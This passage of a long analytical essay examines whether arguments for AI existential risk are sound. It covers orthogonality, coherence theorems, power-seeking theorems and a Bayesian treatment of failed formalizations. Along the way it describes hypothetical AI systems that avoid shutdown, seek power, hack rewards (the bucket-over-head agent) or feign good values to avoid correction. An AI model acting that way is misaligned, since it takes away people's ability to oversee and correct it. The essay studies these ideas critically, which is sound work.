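Scott Alexander had already argued with Cowen that spring, though over a different claim. Cowen had written in a blog post that nobody can foresee the effects of a technology as radical as the printing press or AI, and that extinction, like every other imaginable future, is only a distant possibility. *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander's response on Astral Codex Ten, objects to reasoning from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine". If astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, the situation would be extremely uncertain, and people would be right to worry.

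Alexander also argues that an estimate based on past cases depends on which cases are used. The risk looks near zero if AI is compared with earlier major inventions, none of which has killed everyone. It looks near 100% if AI is compared with the arrival of more intelligent human species, which by Alexander's count have replaced their predecessors about a dozen times. Anyone who uses either figure has to explain why AI belongs with those cases and not the others. Listing 100 possible futures and giving each a 1% chance doesn't justify a low figure either, since the futures may not be equally likely.

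These points hold against the blog post. They are weaker against the EconTalk remark, which is a request for a model, with no claim that the lack of one implies safety. Alexander puts the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, and it is reasonable to ask where that number comes from. His advice to assign 50% to a statement about which one knows nothing also has a problem, because the probability depends on how the alternatives are listed. "The ball is red" gets 50% if the alternatives are red and not red, and a third if they are red, blue and green.

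Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, reports that by 2026 Cowen was instead challenging people worried about AI to make predictions that others could invest on. Yglesias answers that most of the investment advice he has received from them was optimistic, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. They expect AI to become extremely powerful, and for most investors that matters more than whether the chance of extinction is 5% or 85%. A bet on extinction is also impractical because nobody would be alive to collect the winnings.

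Cowen now publicly expects AI to change a great deal. He wrote in the summer of 2026 that "not much" could stop or significantly slow its advance, and he signed a statement by economists and others that AI may become radically more powerful within 10 years. According to a Cato Institute podcast host's summary, the statement warns of large-scale job losses and calls for "guardrails" but does not mention extinction. Cowen still does not seem to accept the argument that AI might kill everyone.

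### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, tried to find a sound version of what they call the standard argument. They reconstruct it from two premises:

- The singularity claim: developers may well create superintelligent AI, and people would be unable to control it.
- The orthogonality thesis, which comes from Bostrom: any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

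The argument concludes that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The singularity claim is plausible for general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, and includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. The orthogonality thesis is plausible for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given goal. The argument is valid only if the word has the same meaning in both premises, so it is invalid as it stands.

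Müller and Cannon then apply each meaning of intelligence throughout the argument. People can reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them, so a system that far exceeds people in nearly every domain should be able to do so too. Müller and Cannon see no reason to assume that such a system would keep its original goal. If intelligence is only instrumental, aSystem can be superhuman at pursuing a goal without being dangerous. Go programs already are, and they threaten nobody because they only compute moves on the board.

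A Go program would have to reason about more than the game to become dangerous. Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved one that works out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose. They ask why a program able to think of this could not also realize that some things matter more than winning at Go. Any line between the thoughts it can and cannot have looks arbitrary to them.

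Müller and Cannon consider two ways to repair the argument. The first is to assume that no goal is better than any other, so a system that reflected on its goals would have nothing to discover. They object that people who warn about AI neither state nor defend this assumption. The second is to assume that a system could see that its goals were wrong and still have no motivation to change them. They doubt that this is possible, but concede that if it is, the argument no longer needs the orthogonality thesis.

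A post announcing the paper, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, asked readers of the forum LessWrong to look for mistakes. In the discussion, Müller and Cannon said that they wanted a sound argument but had tried and failed to strengthen the standard one, and they concluded that something was wrong. They acknowledge in the paper that they may have made an error or overlooked a better argument, and they accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

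Defenders of the orthogonality thesis usually reply that an agent can reflect on its goals and still judge any change by the goals it already has. Suppose the Go program considers caring about fair play. It predicts that it would win fewer games because it would turn down some chances to cheat, so it rejects the change. It may understand that people think other things matter more than Go. This reply is close to the repair about motivation, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether someone can recognize a moral reason without being moved by it. So the argument may need a contested extra premise, but it can use "intelligence" in a single sense.

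Carlsmith's version hardly needs the word "intelligence", because it specifies what the systems can do and leaves open whether they would reflect on their goals. The failure Müller and Cannon identify therefore counts more against one formulation than against the family of arguments.

The orthogonality thesis has another ambiguity that is harder to remove. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a forum essay, accuses people who use the thesis of a "switcheroo" in which they defend the claim that great intelligence could in theory go with bad goals, then rely on a stronger claim that makes hostile AI seem more likely than they have shown. Almost any combination of abilities and goals may be possible, but analyzing the meaning of "intelligence" cannot show how often training produces the dangerous ones.

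### A strong claim needs a strong argument

Thorstad finds a similar gap in arguments that use the word "misaligned". A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, because people do not want it to have that goal, but it would not be dangerous. The argument from power-seeking requires a system that cares far too little about whether it disempowers humanity, or that values something else so much that it would accept humanity's loss of power to get it.

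The usual evidence mostly shows mild errors. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and the agent learned to put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent trained to open chests came to value the keys as well, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts that such errors happen but doubts that they will grow severe enough to support the argument. He points out that language models understand human wishes much better than these simple agents did. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

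That answer shows the model understood the moral objection. It is weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do, since a system with bad goals could give the same answer to avoid correction. Still, Thorstad is right that defenders need further evidence to get from "some misalignment is nearly certain" to "severe misalignment is likely."

Thorstad demands that evidence partly because of policy. Fear of existential risk from AI led to an international summit in Britain in 2023 and a bill in California, and he wants an argument as strong as the concern it has caused. He claims that the leading arguments fail to establish their conclusion, though he does not infer that it is false. In his view, people who want governments to act on that conclusion need to do more to support it.

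How strong an argument has to be depends on what it is supposed to justify. *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) describes the reasoning of Jacob Tsimerman, who announced after receiving a Fields Medal that he was leaving mathematics for AI safety. If mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by even 0.1 percentage points, they would save about 8 million lives in expectation (0.001 × 8 billion). A modest argument may justify some mathematicians changing jobs, as long as there is reason to think their work would have any such effect. An argument for halting AI development has to outweigh all the harm a halt would do, including the loss of medicines that AI would have helped to discover.

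### The argument from failure

None of these writers argues in so many words that repeated failure makes the conclusion unlikely. But their complaints suggest an argument of that kind, and its most persuasive form has three premises:

1. Able people have tried for years to make the arguments precise.
2. If the main concepts were clear, those people would probably have succeeded by now.
3. Their attempts keep breaking at the same word, as one would expect if the word had no single meaning that worked throughout.

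It would follow that the concepts are probably confused and that arguments relying on them are probably unsound as they stand.

The first premise is true, but the effort has come from a few small groups and has been smaller than Cowen's 20 years suggests. The earliest formal attempt on power-seeking dates from 2015, and only a handful followed in the next decade. These attempts were not independent, since most of them, as Thorstad notes, build on the model of Turner and colleagues. They share its method of counting goals, so a flaw in that method would affect them all. Tsimerman announced a Mathematical AI Safety Institute only in September 2026. Gowers, who agreed to join its scientific advisory panel, thinks mathematicians have the right training to contribute, but admits that he avoided thinking hard about the subject until recently.

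The second premise is weaker. A clear statement can take centuries to prove. Fermat's Last Theorem mentions only whole numbers and their powers, but mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove it. A theorem about which goals an AI system will probably have would require a theory of what neural networks learn from training. Without such a theory, attempts will fail however clear the word "goal" is. A theorem is not a reliable sign of clarity either, since some theorems are true by definition.

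So this case depends mostly on the third premise. A missing theory and a confused concept would both produce failures, but a confused concept should produce failures in which each precise definition makes one premise true and another false. The best place to look for this pattern is the coherence argument, because the mathematics behind it is complete and uncontroversial.

### The coherence argument

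In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about preferences between lotteries. They assumed the following:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it prefers L to M and M to N, it prefers L to N.
- Continuity: if it prefers L to M and M to N, some gamble between L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: if it prefers L to M, it also prefers a coin flip between L and N to a coin flip between M and N, and likewise for any other odds.

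An agent that satisfies all four acts as if it gave each outcome a number, its utility, and preferred whichever lottery had the higher expected utility:

L is preferred to M exactly when E[u | L] > E[u | M]

The theorem assumes that agents satisfy these conditions. The coherence argument is meant to show that capable real agents will satisfy them, because others could exploit them if they did not. Suppose a trader prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, which violates transitivity. Starting with an apple, the trader pays a penny to swap it for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for an apple. The trader now has an apple again but three fewer pennies. A capable AI system would presumably notice this and stop. The argument's conclusion is that such a system will therefore act like a maximizer of expected utility.

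Critics doubt the completeness condition most. A graduate may be unable to rank a career as a surgeon against one as a violinist. If she were indifferent between them, an extra £100 a year for the surgeon would make her prefer surgery. It does not, so she neither prefers one career to the other nor is indifferent between them.

A gap like this could leave the graduate open to exploitation. She could give up the better-paid surgeon's job for the violinist's, since she does not prefer the one she has, and then give up the violinist's job for the worse-paid surgeon's, which is plainly worse than her first. Elliott Thornley points out in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that she can avoid this loss by never choosing an option worse than one she has already turned down. Having given up the better-paid surgeon's job, she would refuse the worse-paid one. Nobody can exploit her in this way,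 yet no single utility function describes her preferences, because the violinist's job would have to score the same as both surgeon's jobs, which differ by £100.

People had taken the coherence theorems to show that an agent must either act as an expected utility maximizer or risk choosing a strategy that is worse for it than another it could have chosen. Thornley concludes that no theorem shows this. Adam Bales likewise argues in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2025) that the simple argument from exploitation fails, though he thinks the way it fails is useful for working out how to model advanced AI.

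Defenders have a good reply in *Why Not Subagents?* (John Wentworth and David Lorell, 2023), which compares an agent with gaps in its preferences to a committee whose members can each veto a trade, and argues that the members would gain by making deals in advance. Suppose the committee will face one of two trades, each with probability 1/2. In one, Ann gains 2 units of value and Bob loses 1. In the other, Bob gains 2 and Ann loses 1. If each vetoes the trade that hurts them, both get nothing, but if they agree beforehand to accept whichever trade comes up, each has an expected gain of ½ × 2 − ½ × 1 = 0.5. The committee then behaves as if it were maximizing the sum of Ann's and Bob's utilities.

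This shows that an agent able to plan ahead and keep to its plans has a reason to act more like a maximizer, but not which utility function it will act on. If other trades were expected, both members might find a different deal just as acceptable, and an observer who had inferred a utility function from the first deal could mispredict the second.

In 2018, Rohin Shah raised an objection that does not depend on completeness: any behaviour maximizes some utility function. A robot that only twitches is a perfect maximizer of expected utility if its utility function assigns 1 to every history of the world in which it makes exactly the twitches it does make, and 0 to every other history. The trader who pays three pennies to get an apple back is also a perfect maximizer if the function assigns the highest utility to that sequence of trades.

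In the broad sense, "maximizes expected utility" can describe every possible system, so it doesn't help predict whether a system will seek power. In the narrow sense, it describes an agent that scores lasting outcomes, such as how much money it ends up with, and that agent might well seek power. But none of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions requires an agent to care about such outcomes. The coherence argument seemed to show that capable systems would be dangerous because it established the broad sense and people drew conclusions from the narrow one. The sceptic predicts this kind of shift in meaning when a concept is confused.

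Defenders can give up the claim that coherence alone produces dangerous goals and argue instead that a system that already cares about outcomes in the world has a reason to become more consistent, because wasting resources sets it back by its own standards. Grace defended a version of this in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), a reply to Shah. Defenders can also appeal to demand, since companies will pay for systems that get things done. Shah went on to ask whether people would build goal-directed systems for such reasons. These arguments are less impressive than a theorem about all rational agents, but they could be true, and people can check them against the systems companies build.

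Thornley still took the danger seriously after the failure, and has since proposed using incomplete preferences to make AI systems safer. An agent with no preference between being shut down sooner or later would have little reason to use resources to prevent a shutdown. The failed attempt at a general theorem exposed its reliance on complete preferences, which designers might be able to avoid.

### Which word breaks

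Grace later questioned the term "goal-directed", which extends the problem beyond the coherence argument. The term can mean only that some utility function fits a system's behaviour, as with Shah's robot. It can also mean making plans to finish a task, as a good assistant must. The argument for catastrophe requires something closer to pursuing one outcome everywhere, at the expense of almost everything else. Grace adds that nobody knows how strongly training and commercial pressure push systems in that direction, or how far they would have to move that way to become dangerous.

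The third premise is not literally true, because the attempts fail on different words. Müller and Cannon's reconstruction fails on "intelligence", Thorstad objects to "misaligned" and "power", and the coherence argument fails on "maximizes expected utility". But they fail in a similar way, since in each case a mild reading of the term is easy to support, while the argument needs a severe reading to reach catastrophe. A sceptic can fairly say that this happens too often to be a coincidence.

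But most of these words describe things that come in degrees, unlike "confirms", which covered two different relations until Carnap separated them. A system can be slightly or severely misaligned, and can plan for an hour or for decades. Two readings of such a word may differ only in degree, and measurement could resolve the difference without anyone abandoning the concept. The power-seeking theorems also mostly fail for a different reason. They give equal weight to every goal they allow, and a better definition of "goal" would not show whether that is justified.

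## The case that repeated failure says little

A theorem needs hypotheses that support a proof, but the argument behind it may not need the same ones. Defenders of the power-seeking argument can therefore accept that the theorems so far fit real systems badly and still deny that this is much evidence against the argument. Some expect better theorems once the necessary mathematics is developed. Others doubt that anyone will ever find exact definitions, but point out that many useful concepts lack them.

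### Hypotheses chosen for the proof

Jacob Bernoulli's law of large numbers, published in 1713, is that in a long series of trials, such as coin tosses, the share of successes will probably be close to the chance of success on each trial. His proof assumed that this chance never changes. That assumption fails for an insurer whose customers face different risks, but the insurer is still right to expect a steady share of claims. Suppose each of 10,000 customers makes at most one claim, independently of the others, and customer i makes one with probability pᵢ. The variance of the number of claims is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and no term exceeds 1/4. The standard deviation is therefore at most √2,500 = 50 claims, or half a percentage point, whatever the mix of risks. Assuming equal chances made Bernoulli's proof manageable, but his insight did not depend on that assumption.

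It does depend on claims being roughly independent. If one flood can hit every customer, the share who claim may be 1% one year and 90% the next, and a better proof won't change that.

According to the lag view, most of the false hypotheses in the AI theorems resemble Bernoulli's assumption of equal chances. Researchers chose them because they could prove something with them, so their falsity reflects the limits of the available mathematics. Paul Krugman has described a similar delay in economics.

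Turner took roughly this view of his own work in December 2019, when he toned down his claims about an early theorem. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* he still called his reasoning about tic-tac-toe a strong conceptual argument, though a few technicalities kept him from formalizing it directly. Tic-tac-toe resembles the Pac-Man example because a player who keeps playing can still reach many final boards. One technicality was that an agent may end up cycling through several states instead of staying in one. Turner thought a reasonable reader could see that such a detail would not make power-seeking go away. He expected that if he never proved the general theorem, he would present the work less aggressively to other AI researchers but change his mind about little else.

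Turner turned out to be right that the argument could do without one assumption, optimality. His 2022 paper with Tadepalli required only retargetability, and he explains on his website, TurnTrout, that the earlier results had really depended on this property. The newer theorems cover agents that minimize expected utility as well as agents that maximize it, and agents that pick the best of a few randomly sampled plans. A critic who had dismissed the whole argument because real systems are not optimal would have given too much weight to an assumption the proof didn't need.

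The equal weighting of goals looks more like independence. If training makes power-seeking goals very unlikely, their number does not matter. A proponent of the lag view can attribute the lack of a theorem here to the missing theory of training, but cannot assume that such a theory will support the argument.

### From philosophy to software

Causation is a good example of an idea that stayed vague for a long time before it became exact. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group working on the theory of safe AI, gave this example in MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* (2013). For centuries philosophers asked how to learn what causes what, and some thought it impossible without experiments. In the 1990s Judea Pearl and others showed that observations alone are sometimes enough, and engineers then wrote software that can infer causes from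 a dataset in seconds.

Suppose a bell rings whenever at least one of two fair coins lands heads. Knowing how one coin landed doesn't help us predict the other. But if we look only at the tosses after which the bell rang, the results are related. Each coin landed heads 2/3 of the time, but always landed heads when the other landed tails. A common cause usually produces the reverse pattern, in which two things are related until we take the cause into account. So we can identify the bell as an effect of the coins from a table of results, even if the table doesn't record which came first. This inference assumes that no two influences cancel exactly.

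Muehlhauser also gave an example from MIRI's own field, Douglas Hofstadter's idea of superrationality. Hofstadter had suggested that players who know they reason alike should cooperate even when each would gain by cheating the other. Participants in MIRI's workshops formalized most of the idea by studying computer programs that can read each other's code.

Muehlhauser admits that people are much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics than at turning mathematics into engineering, because they tend to leave something out. One example is Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and gives shorter programs more weight, halving the weight for each extra bit of length. Some very able people declared that it solved the problem of how to learn from experience, but Muehlhauser thinks it falls short for fairly subtle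 reasons.

Causation is also a success he picked with hindsight. He does not count the ideas that philosophers worked on for centuries without a similar breakthrough, so the example shows that a good idea can take a long time to formalize, but not how often ideas that remain unformalized for that long turn out to be good.

### The spherical cow

In an online exchange with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Turner brought up the old joke about a physicist who solves a dairy farmer's problem by first assuming a spherical cow. Ngo thought it was a mistake to study optimal policies at all, and asked what the optimal policy for a human would be. It would be the best possible arrangement of neurons for having descendants. A person with that arrangement would probably be born knowing an enormous amount, and thinking about them tells us nothing about how actual people behave.

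Turner answered that developers often train agents with algorithms that provably approach the optimal policy eventually. Ngo replied that the proofs apply to almost none of the systems anyone cares about, and Turner had already conceded that nobody used the algorithms with proofs "for real stuff". Turner's better argument was that optimal agents are an easier problem to start with. He said that someone who starts with a simplified model, such as a spherical cow, and then asks which differences from real cows matter will do better than someone who refuses to consider the model.

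Ngo accepted simplification in general, but he argued that some simple models describe a different phenomenon, and that people who study them end up understanding the real one less well. In a small enough problem, an optimal policy can be a table that lists the right move for every situation. Ngo called this a cheat sheet, which is different from skill even if both produce the same moves. He compared Turner to someone who can model a cow as a sphere only by making it infinitely heavy. The model appears to predict that the cow will roll downhill, but it actually predicts that the cow will swallow the hill. Ngo added that he could say useful things about real systems without knowing what was optimal. For example, he knew almost nothing about the best way to play the video game StarCraft, but he knew that AlphaStar, an AI system that plays it well, would not take over the world.

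Turner then offered a more modest use for the theorems. They cannot predict what a very capable agent will do, but they can rule some things out. He had no idea how Garry Kasparov would open a game of chess, but he was sure that Kasparov would not let him win in two moves. Similarly, if people can easily see that most goals are better served by staying on, a superintelligent system will see it too. This argument only requires an agent at least as good as we are at spotting bad plans, so the complaint about optimality does not apply to it.

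It is more vulnerable to Ngo's other complaint, that the theorems concern reward functions, which developers use during training, whereas instrumental convergence concerns the goals a system has afterwards. Ngo imagined a case in which neural networks easily learn to follow rules but struggle to learn to plan towards outcomes. Training on almost any reward would then produce an agent that earned high reward without ever seeking power as a means to something else. Turner agreed that this was an important consideration, but remained "highly skeptical" that his theory made anyone's reasoning worse.

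Turner later changed his mind. In a note added to the exchange, he wrote that Ngo had been very right about optimal policies, and that not listening to him was "a serious error" that had made Turner's own work much less useful. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, from March 2024, he says he misdirected thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems because of the idea that reinforcement learning produces systems that try to maximize reward. By September 2024 he was much less pessimistic about the technical problem of aligning AI, and attributed most of the remaining risk to misuse.

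Turner has kept the theorems but now takes them to be about the goals an agent represents internally and plans with, rather than the best policy for a reward function. He writes on TurnTrout that the 2022 results are informative about the default incentives of decision-makers that care about outcomes, such as how many diamonds a decision leads to. He thinks the 2022 paper might apply to realistic agents, and regards the earlier focus on optimal policies as misleading.

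This history only partly supports the lag view. The early proofs assumed optimal behaviour, and better proofs removed that assumption. But confusing reward with goals was a mistake about what the theorems described, and better mathematics would not have corrected it. The word "goal" had meant both the score that developers use in training and whatever the trained system ends up pursuing. Still, the argument survived when Turner separated the two. It became an argument about systems that pursue outcomes, and whether training produces such systems is an open question.

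### Concepts that never get a definition

Ngo thought the philosophical attempt to define knowledge was one of the abstractions that had misled people. That attempt has famously failed many times, yet few philosophers conclude that nobody knows anything or that the word "know" is meaningless.

According to the traditional definition, you know something if it is true, you believe it, and your belief is justified. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published two cases in which a person meets all three conditions but does not seem to know. In both, the person has a justified but false belief and infers from it something that happens to be true. Philosophers tried adding a fourth condition, that the belief must not rest on a false one.

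The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) gives a counterexample to this repair too. James is sitting in a park and sees what looks like a dog, so he believes there is a dog there. He is actually looking at a robot that nobody could tell from a real dog by sight, and he has no idea that such robots exist. A real dog is lying a few feet away, out of his sight. James's belief is true and justified, and it does not rest on a false premise, because he did not infer it from anything. But he was lucky to be right, and most people would say he did not know there was a dog there.

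Critics found counterexamples to later repairs as well, and in 1994 Linda Zagzebski gave a recipe for producing them. It works against any extra condition that a justified belief could meet while still being false. The critic describes a false belief that meets the condition, then changes the story so that the belief is true by coincidence. The person now satisfies the whole definition by luck. The recipe does not work against a condition that guarantees truth, but definitions with such a condition have run into other trouble, and no definition of knowledge has won wide acceptance.

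Timothy Williamson concluded in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that philosophers had been wrong to try to build a definition of knowledge from other ingredients, because he thinks knowledge is more basic than they are. He does not think the concept is confused, though, and he says a good deal about it. You can know only what is true, for instance, and he holds that your evidence consists of exactly the things you know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there is no simple argument for his position. Its support comes from how much a theory can explain if it treats knowledge as basic.

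According to McGinn's *Footnote to “Is Knowledge True Justified Belief?”*, Gettier arguably refuted one very demanding idea of what an analysis should look like, which is no reason for pessimism about philosophical theorizing in general. Edward Craig started from what the concept of knowledge is for, which he took to be picking out people whose word we can rely on. He accepted an account that serves this purpose despite its counterexamples, much as Carnap allowed an explication to depart from ordinary usage.

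If philosophers have found satisfactory definitions for very few interesting concepts, then the lack of one for "power" or "goal-directed" is hardly evidence of a special problem. This seems right, but the definitions of knowledge failed because people largely agreed about the cases. Nearly everyone who hears about James gives the same verdict, so a definition that contradicts it has to be rejected. People agree less about whether Grace's tidying machine, which runs on if-then rules, is goal-directed in the sense that matters. If they cannot agree, then the trouble with the term goes beyond the lack of a definition.

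### Momentum or fitness

Ngo had raised a more general version of this question in 2018, when he asked whether rationality and intelligence are more like momentum or more like the fitness of an organism, roughly its tendency to leave descendants. Physicists can define momentum with a short equation and prove things about it. Biologists cannot do the same for fitness, because an equation for it in terms of simpler traits would have to include practically the organism's whole body, its genes and its surroundings. Ngo called the view that rationality and intelligence are like momentum "realism about rationality", and he did not share it.

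People with that outlook tend to find it natural to think that there is an ideal theory of decision-making, that advanced AI will take the form of an agent, and that contradictory preferences are a serious defect even in someone who never suffers from them. Ngo doubted this mainly because the intelligence we can examine, in people, animals and neural networks, is messy. We can predict a neighbour's behaviour quite well by treating her as a consistent agent with beliefs and goals. Ngo wondered whether applying this model to a far more intelligent being was like using Newton's physics at high speeds, where it becomes slightly inaccurate, or like a caveman's guesses about outer space.

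Several people replied that fitness was a poor example of something that resists mathematics. Population geneticists define it as an expected number of descendants and use it in exact equations. Researchers have since applied one of these, the Price equation, to AI training. Fitness is hard to compute from an animal's anatomy, but geneticists can estimate it from data. Physicists, biologists and economists also build successful models from fuzzy concepts such as "atom" and "demand".

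Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, accepted that rationality was probably more like fitness than momentum, but did not think this mattered much. Biologists still wanted a theory of evolution, and he wanted a similar theory of rational agents. Daniel Filan was more optimistic and expected a theory of reasoning with limited time and memory to be about as neat as electromagnetism, which also needs measured facts about materials before it can describe a real device. He said that if he was wrong, he would be more interested in experiments on neural networks and less interested in theories of learning.

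Another participant compared the two camps to early astronomers. One group insists that the planets move in circles and that only the circles' sizes remain to be found. The other says that nature is too complicated for any simple rule. The first group is wrong about circles, but the people who work out the orbits will build on its approach. Ngo answered that planets happen to be easy to formalize and impossible to experiment on. If the question were what makes people happy or new companies succeed, the second group could make progress by trying things, while the first would write increasingly elegant equations based on unjustified assumptions.

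Ngo later narrowed his claim, saying that inexact concepts can be real but often stop making sense when people push them to an extreme. Calling one animal fitter than another is useful, but a "perfectly fit" animal would have to be something like one that lives forever and has infinitely many offspring. "More intelligent" may likewise be a useful comparison even if perfect rationality doesn't exist. This matters for AI risk arguments because many of them describe an ordinary agent and then imagine it with far greater abilities.

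### Short inferences and long ones

A defender who says that "power" or "goal-directed" will never have an exact definition has to accept a limit on what arguments using those terms can support. One of Demski's critics in the same discussion explained why. Programmers can build a search engine on logic gates, with many layers between them, because each layer behaves almost exactly as the one above requires. An imprecise theory usually supports only one further layer. Doctors can infer from natural selection that overusing antibiotics will breed resistant bacteria, which is one step from the theory. The critic doubted that anyone could stack several more conclusions on that one without losing precision at each step.

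Suppose that an inexact term keeps its intended meaning through each step of an argument with probability 0.9, independently of the other steps. It keeps that meaning through two steps with probability 0.81, and through six with probability of about 0.53. These figures are made up, and the conclusion might still be true for other reasons even if the term shifts. But they show how a term that causes hardly any trouble in a short argument can make a longer one unreliable.

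Filan replied that layers can make up for each other's faults. A few transistors in a computer can fail without stopping it, because engineers plan for some failures, and economists can model a market well even if some of the people in it behave irrationally. He also thought people had built successful companies, and even governments, on theories of management and liberty that were far from exact. The critic did not dispute the examples but counted them as one step from theory to practice. Filan acknowledged that the examples also benefited from a great deal of trial and error. An argument about the first AI system able to overpower humanity cannot rely on that.

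The inference from "this system plans to finish its task" to "it will avoid being switched off if it can" is short, and an inexact notion of planning may well be enough for it. Carlsmith's conclusion requires a much longer inference, in which the same notion has to apply to systems nobody has built and to motives strong enough to permanently disempower humanity. A defender can reach that conclusion by checking the term against evidence along the way, but not just by pointing out that "knowledge" has no definition either.

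### A defence that fits any argument

The obvious objection is that anyone can explain failure this way. An astrologer whose predictions resist exact statement can say that the mathematics of planetary influence is not ready yet, or that the influence is real but too subtle to define. Neither excuse depends on whether astrology is true. Using both is worse, because the first implies that a theorem will come and the second that it never will, so someone who uses both can explain any result.

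Williamson is willing to leave knowledge undefined, but he has complained that philosophers who want to explain meaning without appealing to truth have neither developed their programme in detail nor given serious evidence that they could. He, by contrast, had tried to show what his own undefined concept could do.

The lag defence is respectable when the defender names the missing tool and explains which false hypothesis it would remove. The description has to be specific enough that others can recognize the tool when it arrives and tell whether the argument still fails with it. Turner has done part of this. In another post on TurnTrout, he describes the result he most wanted as instrumental convergence "for policies trained via reinforcement learning", and promises a formal criterion for it. A proof would have to replace the count of possible goals with an account of which goals training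 tends to produce. That request is specific and could go against him, because the account might show that training rarely produces goals that reward seeking power. The astrologer has made no comparable request, and would have to say what planetary influence does before anyone could tell which mathematics was missing.

Someone who expects no exact definition has to show that people can use the concept successfully. People should mostly agree on new cases, and the concept should help them predict things they would otherwise have missed. "Knowledge" easily passes the first test. "Fitness" does well on both, because biologists can measure it in one generation and use it to predict the next. "Goal-directed" works for a chess program, which we can expect to block a threat of checkmate even without knowing how it was built. We would have more reason to trust the concept if researchers could use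 it to predict how newly trained systems will behave in situations unlike their training, and do so better than they could from the systems' past behavior alone.

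## How far a run of failures should change one's mind

Attempts to formalize an argument will fail if its concepts are confused, but also if the mathematics it needs does not exist yet. The failures can still favour one explanation over another, and Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each. The rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis before the failures by the probability that the attempts would fail if that hypothesis were true. It then divides each product by the sum of all the products, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

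### Five failures and three hypotheses

Suppose an informal argument is either sound and possible to formalize with existing mathematics, sound but in need of tools that nobody has developed, or based on a confused concept. An attempt to formalize it succeeds if it produces a theorem that fits real systems and has roughly the argument's conclusion. Theorems that are true by definition do not count, so attempts to formalize a confused argument never succeed.

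| Hypothesis | Starting probability | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that five all fail | Probability after five failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, and can be formalized now | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Sound, but tools are lacking | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| Confused | 0.40 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 |

If existing mathematics is good enough, each attempt fails with probability 0.6, so five independent attempts all fail with probability 0.6⁵, or about 0.078. Multiplying by the starting probability of 0.30 gives 0.023. The same products for the other two possibilities are 0.271 and 0.400, and all three add up to 0.694. Dividing 0.023 by 0.694 gives about 0.03, so the five failures lower the probability that existing mathematics is good enough from 0.30 to about 0.03.

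Five failures almost rule out the idea that the argument is sound and ready to formalize, but they barely help distinguish missing tools from confusion. The odds of missing tools against confusion fell only from 3:4 to about 2.7:4, and it would take about 34 failures to halve them. Confusion became more probable mainly because the first hypothesis lost probability, which was divided between confusion and missing tools. The probability that the argument is sound fell from 0.60 to 0.42, a real but modest change.

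These inputs are only illustrative. If an attempt has a 10% chance of success even when the tools are lacking, because researchers sometimes develop a tool along the way, the probability of confusion after five failures is 0.67 instead of 0.58. The result also depends on the starting probabilities. With the success rates in the table and the two sound hypotheses equally likely at the start, five failures roughly double the odds of confusion, so someone who began at 10% ends at 18%. A sceptic and a defender who agree about the evidence can therefore still disagree about the argument.

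The list also omits the possibility that the argument is clear but has a false premise. Failed proofs would make this more likely too, so part of the 0.58 should go to that possibility.

### When absence of evidence counts

Finding nothing is evidence of absence, but it is weak evidence if the search would probably have found nothing anyway. The philosopher Elliott Sober examined when the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is true, using missing fossils as one of his examples. If a dig had only a 1% chance of turning up a species that once lived at the site, an empty dig multiplies the odds that it lived there by 0.99. If the dig had a 90% chance, an empty one multiplies them by 0.1. In the first case, the evidence is so weak that the saying is good practical advice.

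Matthew Brewer thinks this approach misses something about how scientists work. Brewer points out in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* that people who study the distant past appeal to missing evidence even when they did not much expect to find any. Brewer thinks they do this because it helps them investigate related hypotheses. That does not make the missing evidence any stronger, but it is a sensible way to use a failed proof. Someone who fails to prove that trained systems seek power can then ask what a proof would have required.

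How much a failure counts therefore depends on how good the attempt was. If each attempt had only a 10% chance of success even with the right mathematics available, instead of 40%, five failures would raise the probability of confusion only from 0.40 to 0.47. The attempts on the power-seeking argument came from a few small groups over ten years, so 10% may be closer to the truth. Dellsén similarly argues in *Realism and the absence of rivals* that how likely a scientific theory is to have rivals that fit the evidence equally well depends on social and historical factors, such as the structure of scientific communities.

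### Attempts that share a flaw

The calculation treated the five attempts as independent, but most of the real attempts share Turner and colleagues' method of counting rearrangements of rewards. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that even the later theorem about retargetable decision-makers relies on this method.

Suppose the argument is sound and existing mathematics is good enough, but there is a 1 in 3 chance that the method shared by all five attempts cannot work. If it can work, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.6. One attempt taken alone still has a 40% chance, as before. The chance that all five fail, however, is now

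1/3 + 2/3 × 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.34

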